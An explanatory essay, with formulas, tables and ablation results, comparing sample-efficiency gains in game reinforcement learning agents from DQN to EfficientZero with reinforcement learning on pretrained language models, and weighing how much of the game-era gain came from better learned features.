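# Pretrained priors versus learning from scratch: does the sample-efficiency record of game reinforcement learning carry over to language models?

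## Two starting points for reinforcement learning, and the argument from their difference

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, which uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The agent learns by changing these weights. A rollout is one complete attempt under the current policy, such as a full game or an answer to a question.

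Researchers have applied reinforcement learning (RL) from two very different starting points. From 2015 they trained agents for Atari video games, and later for simulated robots, using networks with random initial weights. More recently, AI companies have used RL to improve the mathematics and programming of language models, which have already been trained on an enormous body of text. The amount of practice that game agents needed fell steeply. By 2021 one agent could get close, in about two hours of play, to the performance an earlier agent had reached in more than a month. Whether language models will see a similar fall depends on what caused the fall in games, and on how much of that improvement pretraining has already delivered.

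### A game agent with random weights

DQN, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, set the pattern. It takes in the screen's pixels and estimates, for each joystick action, the total reward that will follow if it takes that action now. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. Its weights start out random, so at first its estimates and play are random too. In a game like Breakout, where the player moves a bat to keep a ball in the air and knock out bricks, some of these random actions happen to put the bat under the ball, which then knocks out a brick and raises the score. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for that action on similar screens. Later passes also raise the estimates for the moments leading up to it, because those moments now lead to a screen with a high estimate.

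The network isn't given the facts that some of the pixels are a ball, that the ball travels in straight lines, or that the joystick moves the bat. Training has to produce an internal encoding of the screen, called a representation or features, that makes such facts easy to extract. In plain DQN, the score is the only signal for building this encoding. The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a standard paradigm in the field, in which a network starts from random weights and usually learns a single task. This is commonly called learning from scratch.

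Learning from scratch is slow. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

### A language model with pretrained weights

Language models undergo RL late in their training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across huge amounts of text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers, without rewards or human labelling. The result is a base model. Developers then often apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, before starting RL. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that compares the final number with the known answer or runs a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

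Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced the whole pipeline at small scale with chess. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the networks on puzzles, with sample lines of play written out before each answer. Finally, they ran RL on puzzles with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

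Developers can skip the SFT stage. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a January 2025 reasoning model, by applying RL directly to a base model. It used a first round of SFT only for the related model R1. Nobody yet skips pretraining, though. Shen and colleagues explain that a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, so one with random weights would almost never earn a reward.

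A common way to turn rewards into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and a checker gives each answer a reward r. Each answer then gets an advantage A, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

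Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update somewhat raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, with a limit on how much a single update can change them. If all eight answers fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

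According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all RL on language models updates the weights directly from rollouts. Some of the best game agents instead first learn a separate model of how the environment responds, then train the policy inside it.

### How to count samples

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines the quantity at issue. For a given task and a given score,

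$$\text{sample efficiency} = \frac{1}{S}$$

where S is the number of samples that an algorithm needs to reach that score. An agent that gets there with half the samples is twice as efficient. Dorner holds the score fixed because score scales are hard to interpret. It is not clear that 2,000 points in a game are twice as good as 1,000 in any useful sense, while half the practice is plainly half the practice. The measure matters most outside simulators, where machines are slow, fragile and expensive to run.

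The two fields count samples differently. For a game agent, a sample is a single step, meaning one frame or one decision. For a language model, it is usually a whole rollout, which can run to thousands of tokens. Raw sample counts therefore can't be meaningfully compared across the two fields, but ratios between methods within each field can. For example, if one game agent needed a fifth of the frames that another did, that ratio can be compared with the ratio between two language-model methods.

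Atari 100k, the benchmark that Kaiser and colleagues introduced for sample-efficient game agents, reverses Dorner's definition by fixing the number of samples and comparing scores. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent plays 400,000 frames per game, or a little under two hours. DQN used 500 times as many frames.

To compare games with different scoring, researchers use the human-normalised score:

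$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

If random play in some game earns 200 points and a reference human earns 1,200, an agent that earns 700 scores 50%. Papers then report the mean or the median over all the games. The choice matters because an agent can beat the human many times over in one game and fail at another. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* reports that its agent, EfficientZero, scored a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% on Atari 100k. The paper also claims that EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance at 200 million frames with 500 times less data. The benchmark's 26 games leave out some of those where the first reward is hardest to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so the record covers an easier part of Atari.

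The human in this comparison did not start from scratch either. Samuel Knoche emphasizes this in a 2026 essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who redrew a simple platform game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. When they masked the main visual cues for objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and they explored almost at random. An RL agent, which had no prior knowledge of objects to lose, did about as well as before under most of the same changes to a smaller related game.

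### Three jobs for a learner

With the two runs side by side, the cost of learning splits into three jobs.

The Atari agent has to form features from scratch while it learns the game. The language model starts RL with features from pretraining, because predicting the next token of a proof or a program well requires encoding a lot about proofs and programs.

The agent must also sometimes produce good behaviour on its own, because RL strengthens behaviour that has already occurred. The Atari agent relies on luck for this, which is enough in Breakout but almost never works in a game where the first reward requires a long sequence of correct moves. A language model's first attempts at a mathematics problem already look like mathematics, and some of them may be right.

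The learner also has to work out which of its actions earned the reward. A game of Breakout takes thousands of decisions and ends with a total score. DQN spreads the credit over those decisions using running estimates of future reward. GRPO barely does this, since it gives every token in a right answer the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong turn that the model later corrected. It is not obvious that pretraining helps much with assigning credit.

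People often use "pretrained prior" to mean both features and a starting policy. A language model gets both at once, but a network can have the features without the policy. For example, a network trained only to predict the next frame of Breakout might encode the ball and the bat well and still have no tendency to move the bat under the ball.

### The argument

Since RL on language models is only a few years old, someone might predict that it will now repeat the game agents' series of doublings in sample efficiency, but there is a natural objection to this prediction.

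1. Between 2015 and the early 2020s, RL for games and simulated control became much more sample-efficient.
2. Much of that gain came from methods that helped a randomly initialised network learn useful features.
3. A pretrained language model already has useful features.
4. So little of that gain is left for language models.

Premise 1 is well supported by the results on Atari 100k and by Dorner, who found doubling times of roughly 10 to 18 months on Atari. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, where the word "much" is imprecise. Efficiency gains multiply, so if better features account for half of the 500-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, they contribute a factor of about 22 and everything else contributes another 22. Without the gain from features, a language model might still get a 22-fold saving. If features account for four-fifths, about 3.5-fold remains. Both cases fit the phrase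 "much of the gain", but they lead to very different forecasts. The calculation also assumes that these contributions are separable, which may be wrong. A larger network, for instance, might only help once something else has given it good features.

On premise 3, a better pretrained start does seem to make RL more efficient, but by how much is less clear. Shen and colleagues found that networks with longer pretraining improved faster under RL, in chess and again in a check on mathematics. *Odysseus* (2026) makes a more direct comparison on a single video-game task. Conventional RL from scratch needed roughly twice as many samples as RL on a pretrained vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to reach a comparable peak, even with a set of actions that the researchers had designed by hand. A factor of two is small next to 500, though one task is weak evidence. Neither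 result separates the value of good features from the value of a good starting policy, and premise 3 is only about features.

The three premises and their conclusion are a reconstruction. The closest published statement is *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by Shunyu Yao, who researches language-model agents. Yao divides RL into algorithm, environment and priors, and argues that the field spent decades on the algorithm while starting its experiments from scratch and ignoring priors. He thinks this order of priorities may have been exactly backwards. His main example is OpenAI's early programme, which turned games and web pages into training environments. It produced agents that could play the strategy game Dota and control a robotic hand, but it never came close to general computer use, and what an agent learned in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao argues that these agents lacked the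 knowledge that language pretraining supplies.

Yao's own early work complicates this account. In 2019 he applied fine-tuning and RL to GPT-2, an early pretrained language model, to play text adventure games. It still took millions of RL steps to get better at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to new ones, so a pretrained prior alone did not make learning sample-efficient. Yao argues that letting the model reason in words before it acts made the difference. Reasoning should badly hurt a learner from scratch, because possible thoughts are endless and have no direct effect on the world. He compares the problem to a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. A random pick is worth $500,000 on average, but it is worth nothing if someone adds infinitely many empty boxes. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, and they help only if pretraining has already made the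 useful ones likely. This argument is more about having something worth trying than about features, so it supports a claim close to premise 3 but not quite premise 3 itself.

Yao says that a new method for a particular task might add 5% while the next general model adds 30%, but he offers these figures as an illustration, without measurements to support them. He doesn't forecast how much more sample-efficient RL on language models could become.

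Knoche comes closer to premise 3. He holds that fast learning depends largely on the representations a learner starts with, and that sample efficiency is poorly defined until the priors are specified. However, his subject is the gap between humans and machines, and he would not accept a pessimistic reading of the conclusion. He expects real gains from methods that language-model training does not yet use, above all learning a model of the world and practising inside it, though he thinks most of them will need more computation per example.

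There are two main replies to the argument. The first is that much of the game-era gain came from sources other than feature learning. *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"*, a post by one of the designers of the later Atari agent BBF, credits periodic network resets, larger networks and a changing time horizon alongside self-supervised features. The second is that feature learning can still improve, because features that work well for next-token prediction may not be the best ones for RL tasks.

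## How game agents learned features: auxiliary losses, self-prediction and data augmentation

Much of the evidence that better features made game agents sample-efficient comes from methods published between 2016 and 2020. These methods changed the RL algorithm little and instead changed how the agent trained its encoder, the layers that turn a screen into features. Later agents such as EfficientZero score higher, but the older experiments are still useful because several of them changed one component at a time.

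### Why reward alone trains an encoder poorly

For one remembered step, the loss that trains plain DQN, encoder included, is

$$\Big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_\xi(s_{t+1},a)\,\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ is the network's estimate of the value of taking action $a_t$ on screen $s_t$, $r_t$ is the reward that followed, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. $Q_\xi$ is an earlier copy of the same network. The part in square brackets is the target, and training moves the estimate towards it.

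Early in a Breakout run, the reward is almost always zero and the copy's estimates are close to random, so the target contains almost no information about the ball or the bat. The target also changes whenever training refreshes the copy. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) call reward a "difficult and impoverished signal" for training a whole network. They add that value targets are noisy because of randomness in the policy and errors in the estimates used to compute them.

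The data also make it hard to learn features, because successive frames are nearly identical and an agent on a tight budget sees only 10,000 to 100,000 steps from a few hundred episodes. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) compared five encoders with between 220,000 and 2.4 million weights. They trained each from pixels using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints, on three tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. The larger the encoder, the worse the agent did, which is a sign that the network was overfitting, memorising the few screens it had seen instead of finding features that worked on new ones.

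Shelhamer and colleagues tried to measure how much of an agent's training goes into learning features. They took trained Atari agents, destroyed the output layers that produce the action probabilities and value estimates, kept the remaining weights, and trained the whole network again. These "decapitated" agents recovered far faster than they had first learned, even though they had to find a good policy again. The result somewhat overstates the benefit of features, because the remaining weights came from reward training on the same game and so already suited a good policy for it. Features from any other source would probably help less.

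### Extra things to predict

An obvious remedy is to give the network more to predict by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective, to the RL loss. This can supply an error to learn from at every step, including the many steps without reward.

Jaderberg and colleagues built an agent called UNREAL on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). It started from an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy alongside a critic that predicts future reward. UNREAL stored its recent screens, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and used them for three further tasks, which *DARLA* (2017) lists as follows:

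- **Pixel control.** The network learns extra policies that try to change the pixels in a given part of the screen as much as possible. The size of the change serves as a made-up reward.
- **Reward prediction.** The network takes three consecutive frames from shortly before a reward and predicts the reward at the next step.
- **Value replay.** The critic trains again on stored experience.

The agent learns the pixel-control policies to improve its features and doesn't use them to play. A network that learns how to change a region of the screen has to encode what its actions affect. All the tasks share one encoder, so each task's errors shape the same features.

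Shelhamer and colleagues tested three other tasks on six Atari games. The network had to classify the latest reward as positive, negative or zero, find the frame in a short sequence that had been swapped for one from a nearby moment, and work out which actions the agent had taken between screens. They first trained the encoder on 100,000 steps of random play and then ran ordinary RL. Together, the three tasks improved data efficiency, measured by the area under the score curve, 2.7-fold over the first 10 million updates and 1.3-fold over all 60 million. They estimated that agents reached 95% of the best return 1.4 times as fast on average. On Pong, training on the extra tasks alongside RL worked better than training on them beforehand, probably because the screens an agent sees change as it improves.

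The choice of task mattered a good deal. Learning to reconstruct the screen with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and redraws it, mostly hurt performance. In Breakout, pre-training on the swapped-frame task alone cut the final score to 37% of the baseline, while pre-training on all three tasks raised it to 110%. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only three runs, but none of these results comes near the 500-fold saving in data later claimed for EfficientZero.

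### Telling one screen from another

*CURL* (2020) brought in contrastive learning, which computer-vision researchers were already using to train encoders without labels. At each update, the agent draws a batch of K remembered inputs and makes two randomly cropped versions of each. One encoder turns the first version into a vector called the query, $z_q$. A second encoder turns the other version into a vector called the key, $z_k$. The network then has to match each query with the key from the same screen, with the keys from the other K − 1 screens as wrong answers. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) gives the loss, known as InfoNCE, as

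$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CURL}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_q^\top W z_{k_+})}{\exp(z_q^\top W z_{k_+}) + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\exp(z_q^\top W z_{k_i})}$$

where $z_{k_+}$ is the matching key and W is a learned matrix that scores how similar two vectors are. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right key. With a batch of 32 and no idea which key is right, that probability is 1/32 and the loss is about 3.5. It falls towards zero as the network learns to pick out the right one.

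The key encoder doesn't learn from this loss directly. Its weights ξ trail behind the query encoder's weights θ:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

*Squeezing More from the Stream* sets m = 0.95, so each update moves the key encoder 5% of the way towards the query encoder. This keeps the keys from changing abruptly while the query encoder is trained to match them. The RL algorithm uses the query encoder's features and trains them at the same time.

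CURL's loss needs no reward, but it also ignores the agent's actions. It trains the encoder to record whatever distinguishes one screen from another, whether or not that matters for play. The gains on Atari were small. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) reports a median score of 17.5% for CURL on Atari 100k, compared with 16.1% for Data-Efficient Rainbow, an improved DQN that other researchers had tuned for small amounts of data and that uses no contrastive loss. The paper also cites follow-up results from another agent, RAD, which suggest that most of CURL's benefit came from cropping the images. Researchers still use CURL as a baseline, as in *Gaze on the Prize* (2025).

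### Shifting the image

RAD (Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data) drops the contrastive loss and trains the agent on altered images. Kostrikov and colleagues independently developed much the same idea as DrQ (data-regularised Q).

When DrQ draws an 84×84 screen from the replay buffer, it adds a border of four pixels on each side by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out a random 84×84 window. The result is the same picture, moved by up to four pixels in each direction. There are 81 such windows, so one remembered screen turns into 81 slightly different training inputs, at no cost in play. The method assumes that a small shift f, with a random offset ν, leaves the value of every action unchanged:

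$$Q(s,a) = Q(f(s,\nu),a)$$

DrQ can also use this assumption to steady the target. It shifts the next screen K times, estimates the future reward for each version, and averages:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s',\nu'_k),a'_k\big)$$

The agent chooses each action $a'_k$ from the shifted screen. It then trains its estimates for M shifted versions of the current screen towards the same target y. Noisy targets are one of the faults of learning from reward alone, and averaging removes some of this noise. For simulated robots, Kostrikov and colleagues set K and M to 2. With both set to 1, there is no averaging, and DrQ differs from RAD only in its choice of image changes.

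In the experiment with five encoders, random shifts closed most of the gap between the large and small ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected published scores for the same family of tasks. On a task where a two-legged figure learns to walk, SAC scored 42 and DrQ scored 612 after 100,000 steps of learning from pixels. A version of SAC that received the underlying physical state, and so did not need to learn visual features, scored 891.

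For Atari 100k, the survey gives a median of 5.8% for Efficient DQN and 26.8% once DrQ is added. These results come from Kostrikov and colleagues, who did five runs with different random seeds. They used K = M = 1 on Atari, so the whole gain came from shifting the screens and varying their brightness. The median rose by a factor of 4.6, but Efficient DQN was a very weak baseline. Data-Efficient Rainbow scored nearly three times as much without augmentation. Schwarzer and colleagues made a better comparison by adding shifts and brightness changes to a Rainbow agent in their own code, which raised its median from 20.4% to 34.6%, a factor of 1.7.

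DrQ uses data augmentation to supply the human knowledge that shifting the whole image slightly doesn't change what to do. It has no separate objective for the encoder, but its clearest effect was to keep large encoders from overfitting, so it seems fair to count augmentation among the methods that help a randomly initialised network find useful features.

Data augmentation also let the agent learn more from each step. Kostrikov and colleagues compared one large update per step with four smaller ones. The extra updates worsened overfitting on some tasks without augmentation, but improved sample efficiency with it. Some of the gains in later agents that update more often may therefore come from the combination of augmentation and frequent updates, which makes it difficult to separate each method's contribution.

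### Predicting the agent's own features

Schwarzer and colleagues called their agent SPR, for self-predictive representations. It trains the encoder by predicting what the encoder itself will produce a few moments later. Take a moment in Breakout when the ball is falling to the left of the bat and the agent moves left. The agent stores the moment in its replay buffer. An update later draws it out, together with the five decisions that followed, and processes it like this:

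1. The input is a stack of four successive screens, in grey and at 84×84 pixels, so the ball's direction is visible. The agent shifts the images by up to four pixels and varies the brightness a little.
2. The online encoder, which has three convolutional layers, turns the stack into 64 grids of 7×7 numbers. These 3,136 numbers are the features $z_t$. The part of the network that estimates the value of each action uses them too.
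3. A small transition model takes $z_t$ and the action "left" and predicts the features at the next decision. It then takes its own prediction together with the next action, and so on for five steps. These cover 20 frames, or a third of a second.
4. The replay buffer also holds the screens that really followed. The agent alters those in the same random way, and a target encoder turns them into features.
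5. Further layers compress the predicted and real features into shorter vectors, $\hat{y}$ and $\tilde{y}$, and the loss compares their directions.

The loss is the cosine similarity between each prediction and its target, added up over the K = 5 steps, with a minus sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\tilde{y}_{t+k}^{\top}\,\hat{y}_{t+k}}{\lVert\tilde{y}_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert\hat{y}_{t+k}\rVert}$$

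If every prediction points in exactly the right direction, the loss is −5. The agent trains on the sum of the ordinary Q-learning loss and twice this loss.

There is an easy way to cheat. An encoder that gives the same output for every screen makes its own future perfectly predictable and is useless for play. The target encoder is there to prevent this collapse. Training never adjusts it to make the targets easier to predict. It only copies the online encoder's weights, at a speed set by τ:

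$$\theta_{\text{target}} \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_{\text{target}} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{online}}$$

When Schwarzer and colleagues also let the loss adjust the targets, the median fell from 41.5% to 27.8%. Slow copying mattered less. Without augmentation they used τ = 0.99, so the target encoder moved 1% of the way toward the current encoder at each update. With augmentation, τ = 0 worked best, which makes the target encoder an exact copy of the current one. They suggest that augmentation already provides the stability, and that a slow copy can hold back learning early on, when the agent is using scarce samples on a poor policy.

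Encoding the ball's position and direction helps the Breakout agent predict its own features a third of a second ahead. But any predictable features would give a low SPR loss, whether or not they represent the ball, and only the reward favors features that are useful for playing the game.

Schwarzer and colleagues ran their Rainbow baseline with the same settings and random seeds as SPR, so the separate effects of augmentation and self-prediction are visible:

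| Agent on Atari 100k | Median, human-normalised | Mean, human-normalised | Median, relative to DQN after 50 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.4% | 24.0% | 14.9% |
| Rainbow with augmentation | 34.6% | 48.0% | 27.8% |
| SPR without augmentation | 30.7% | 46.3% | 22.5% |
| SPR with augmentation | 41.5% | 70.4% | 36.1% |

SPR's published improvement in median score over DrQ, the previous best, was 55%. Over Rainbow with the same augmentation, the improvement is 20%. The comparison of means is more favorable to SPR, but two games, Boxing and Up N Down, account for about 30% of its mean. These scores also don't measure how many samples SPR saved in reaching a given level of performance, which Dorner's definition requires.

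Predicting five steps ahead seems to matter most. The median was 30.1% with one-step prediction and 27.1% with no prediction. Both are below the 34.6% that plain Rainbow reached with augmentation and no extra loss, although their means were somewhat higher. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried four contrastive alternatives in the same code, and the medians were lower still, from 17.2% to 23.1%.

### Do the extra losses add anything to augmentation?

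Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, studied this question on a larger scale. They added each of 19 self-supervised losses or pairs of losses to SAC separately, and trained each agent for 100,000 steps on six simulated robot tasks with ten seeds. Six of the 19, CURL and its relatives, compared two versions of an image. Two trained the network to recognise a rotation or a swap in the order of two frames, and two trained it to reconstruct the screen. The other nine predicted part of a step (the action, the reward or the next screen's features) from the rest.

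Eleven of the 19 losses failed to beat SAC with ordinary random cropping. A few did worse than SAC without augmentation, so a badly chosen loss can cancel the benefit of augmentation. None beat RAD or DrQ, which use augmentation alone.

To test whether a better mixture of losses would help, Li and colleagues ran an evolutionary search over the weight of each loss and the strength of the augmentation. The best mixture from a search on all six tasks performed slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ. When a real robot arm had to reach for an object, the agent learned nothing useful without augmentation, and SAC with random cropping beat both CURL and a mixture from the search.

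The comparison with DrQ and RAD puts the losses at a slight disadvantage, because those two agents also use better-chosen image augmentations. Eight of the 19 setups showed some improvement over the ordinary cropping baseline. Still, choosing a good augmentation helped more than choosing a good loss, and it was much simpler.

In Atari tests on seven games with 20 seeds, Li and colleagues found that their Rainbow agent did worse when it learned from altered images. Among the self-supervised losses, only screen reconstruction gave a significant improvement, though it had not stood out on the robot tasks. The augmentation result contradicts the rise from 20.4% to 34.6% that Schwarzer and colleagues found. Li and colleagues took their image changes and settings from CURL, while Schwarzer and colleagues used DrQ's small shifts and brightness changes, updated the network twice per step and tested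 all 26 games. Augmentation may help on Atari only when the changes are mild and the rest of the agent suits them, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

This challenge does not apply to SPR itself, because Li and colleagues did not test its five-step prediction. The closest loss they tested predicts the next screen's features from the current screen and the action. It did not beat DrQ, which is consistent with the SPR results, where predicting one step ahead did not raise the median either.

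### How many of the gains were luck?

Game agents' scores vary a lot between runs, and papers on Atari 100k often used very few runs. CURL's original median score was 24.8% over three seeds, while Schwarzer and colleagues report 17.5% over 20. The two evaluations may differ in more than the number of seeds, but the drop is several times larger than CURL's apparent lead over Data-Efficient Rainbow.

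In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran each method 100 times. SPR's median shifted by about three percentage points between 5 and 100 runs, which is about 36% of its lead over a variant of DrQ. That implies a lead of roughly eight points, whereas the original papers put SPR almost 15 points ahead of DrQ. They concluded that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs. The median is unreliable with fewer runs because the middle two of the 26 games determine it, so good luck in a few games can raise it. They recommend reporting ranges instead of single figures, and using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. In *RLiable*, a summary of this work for Google Research, Agarwal and Castro (2021) warn that the field's habits "might give a false sense of fast scientific progress".

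By this standard, there is little evidence that CURL's contrastive loss helps on Atari. SPR's lead over Rainbow with augmentation is better supported, but it is 6.9 points in median score from ten seeds, and a shift of three points would remove nearly half of it. The evidence is strongest for augmentation. Separate groups have found that it has a large effect on simulated robots, and its 14-point effect on Rainbow is too large for a three-point shift to explain, although the Atari result depends on the recipe.

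Researchers still use auxiliary losses. *Squeezing More from the Stream* applies those of CURL and SPR to agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience. Premise 2 claims that better features produced much of the historical gain. The best-supported contribution to that gain is from data augmentation, which takes little compute and helps prevent overfitting to a few hours of game screens. The evidence that self-supervised losses added a large further gain is much weaker.

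## How much of the game-era gain came from better features

Data augmentation and self-prediction raised median Atari scores by factors of about 1.7 and 1.2, but gains in score can't be compared directly with a 500-fold reduction in data. None of those experiments measured how much of the reduction came from better features, so any estimate must rely on indirect evidence.

### Control with and without images

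An agent can learn to control a simulated robot from pixels or from state, which is the simulator's record of positions and velocities. Learning from state needs no image encoder, so if better visual features drove most of the progress, sample efficiency should have risen much faster on pixels than on state.

Dorner collected learning curves from published papers and recorded how many frames each algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. For each publication date, he took the lowest number of frames any algorithm had needed so far, and he fitted an exponential curve to these values. The fit gives a doubling time for sample efficiency. Papers that set no record still added a point, so long periods without progress lengthen the estimated doubling time.

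The doubling time for Atari was 10 to 18 months, depending on which older agent's score the newer ones had to match. For control from state, it ranged from 5 to 24 months and averaged 11. For control from pixels, it ranged from 4 to 9 months and averaged 5.

A doubling time of T months multiplies sample efficiency by $2^{12/T}$ each year. That is about 2.1 for state-based control and 5.3 for pixels. Because gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is by the number of doublings per year:

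$$1 - \frac{12/11}{12/5} = 1 - \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.55$$

Progress in state-based control was a little less than half as fast as progress on pixels. If better visual features explain all of the difference, they account for about 55% of the rate of progress on pixels.

This estimate is rough, because the share differs widely between the two robots that appear in both groups in similar form. For the two-legged walker, doubling times averaged about 13 months from state and 4 from pixels, so the same calculation gives a share of 68%. For the cheetah, a running robot, they averaged about 8 months from state and 7 from pixels, which gives a share of 11%.

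Several things also suggest that the pixel trend is too steep. It starts in 2018, when the benchmark appeared, while the state-based records go back to 2015. The first pixel agent in the data, D4PG, was weak, which made early improvement easy. Many later pixel papers also focused on sample efficiency, whereas earlier work on control mostly focused on high final scores. Dorner points out that if the trend for one walker task continued, an agent would master the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

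There is also a bias in the other direction, because an agent that receives joint angles still has to learn useful combinations of them in its inner layers. Some of the state-based progress may therefore be progress in features. State-based control has also kept improving since Dorner's data end in 2020. BRO (2024) and SimbaV2 (2025), two agents that build on SAC, rely heavily on larger value networks, which they keep stable with normalisation and other forms of regularisation. Their gains did not require better visual processing, though the larger networks may well learn better features.

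### The Atari record came before CURL, DrQ and SPR

The best sample efficiency Dorner reports on the full set of 57 Atari games dates from 2018, so CURL, DrQ and SPR, which all appeared in 2020, did not contribute to it. Dorner's comparison is incomplete because he had no usable learning curve for MuZero, a strong 2019 agent, and he left out UNREAL because its evaluation followed a different protocol. Still, most of the methods that reduced the amount of data DQN needed in those years changed how it estimated values.

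Hessel and colleagues combined six of these changes in an agent called Rainbow, which they first tested in 2017:

- Double Q-learning corrects a bias in DQN's target. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so the agent picks the action with one copy of the network and takes its value from another.
- Multi-step targets add up the next n real rewards before falling back on an estimate, so news of a reward travels back n steps in one update.
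- Prioritised replay returns more often to remembered moments where the estimate was badly wrong.
- The dueling architecture estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action improves on it.
- Noisy networks explore by adding learned random noise to the weights.
- Distributional learning predicts the spread of possible future rewards as well as their average.

None of the six was mainly a way to learn features. Double Q-learning, multi-step targets and distributional learning all concern judging what worked. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023), which introduced BBF, cites two separate studies in which removing multi-step targets from Rainbow caused a large drop in performance. Dorner attributes much of the progress after 2016 to distributional learning, which other researchers quickly refined and combined with older methods.

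Distributional learning may have worked by improving features, though. C51, the first of these agents, replaces DQN's single estimate of future reward for each action with probabilities for 51 possible totals. Suppose the ball in Breakout is falling fast and the agent has an even chance of reaching it. DQN might estimate a future reward of 5, while C51 might predict a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 10. C51 still chooses the action with the highest average, so the extra detail has to help through training. Learning to tell a safe 5 from a gamble between 0 and 10 may force the network to encode more about the screen, in which case C51 would contain a kind of auxiliary loss. Or predicting probabilities may just make training more stable. Learning curves can't separate these explanations, so the share of the pre-2018 gain that came from features could be close to zero or substantial.

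In 2019, van Hasselt and colleagues and, separately, Kielak improved performance on small data budgets by retuning what was essentially Rainbow, an existing method. They mainly updated the network more often for each step of play. According to Dorner, this improved sample efficiency more than tenfold at the level of the median score. Kielak's version used 32 times as much computation per sample.

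More updates also train the encoder more, so the retuned agents probably had better features after the same amount of play. But those features came from more training on the old objective. Dorner thinks these results reflect new interest in small budgets and little conceptual progress. He also warns that tuning brings diminishing returns and often has to be redone for a new task. If the historical record includes a tenfold gain of this kind, extrapolating from that record is riskier than the smooth doubling times suggest.

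### Removing EfficientZero's parts one at a time

The clearest support for premise 2 comes from EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero. MuZero learns a model of the game, in which an encoder turns the screen into an internal state and a second network predicts the next state and the reward from that state and an action. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to search through many sequences of actions, and it trains its policy to imitate the result. MuZero trains this model only through errors in predicted rewards, values and actions, which gives the model little to learn from in two hours of play.

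EfficientZero makes three changes. Its consistency loss trains the model's predicted next state to match the encoder's output for the actual next screen, much as SPR does. Its value prefix predicts the running sum of rewards instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a motionless bat will miss the ball but hard to predict the exact frame when the point will be lost, and a sum over several frames avoids that problem. Its off-policy correction adjusts for stored games, whose rewards reflect the weaker policy that played them. For older games, the agent uses fewer of the recorded rewards and runs a fresh search to estimate the rest.

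*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* gives scores on Atari 100k for the full agent, for versions with one change missing, and for MuZero with the same settings:

| Agent | Mean, human-normalised | Median, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without off-policy correction | 147% | 83.6% |
| Without value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
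| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

The median score rises 4.8-fold from MuZero to EfficientZero, and removing the consistency loss cuts it 3.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that drop equals 74% of the gain. Using the mean score instead gives 64%.

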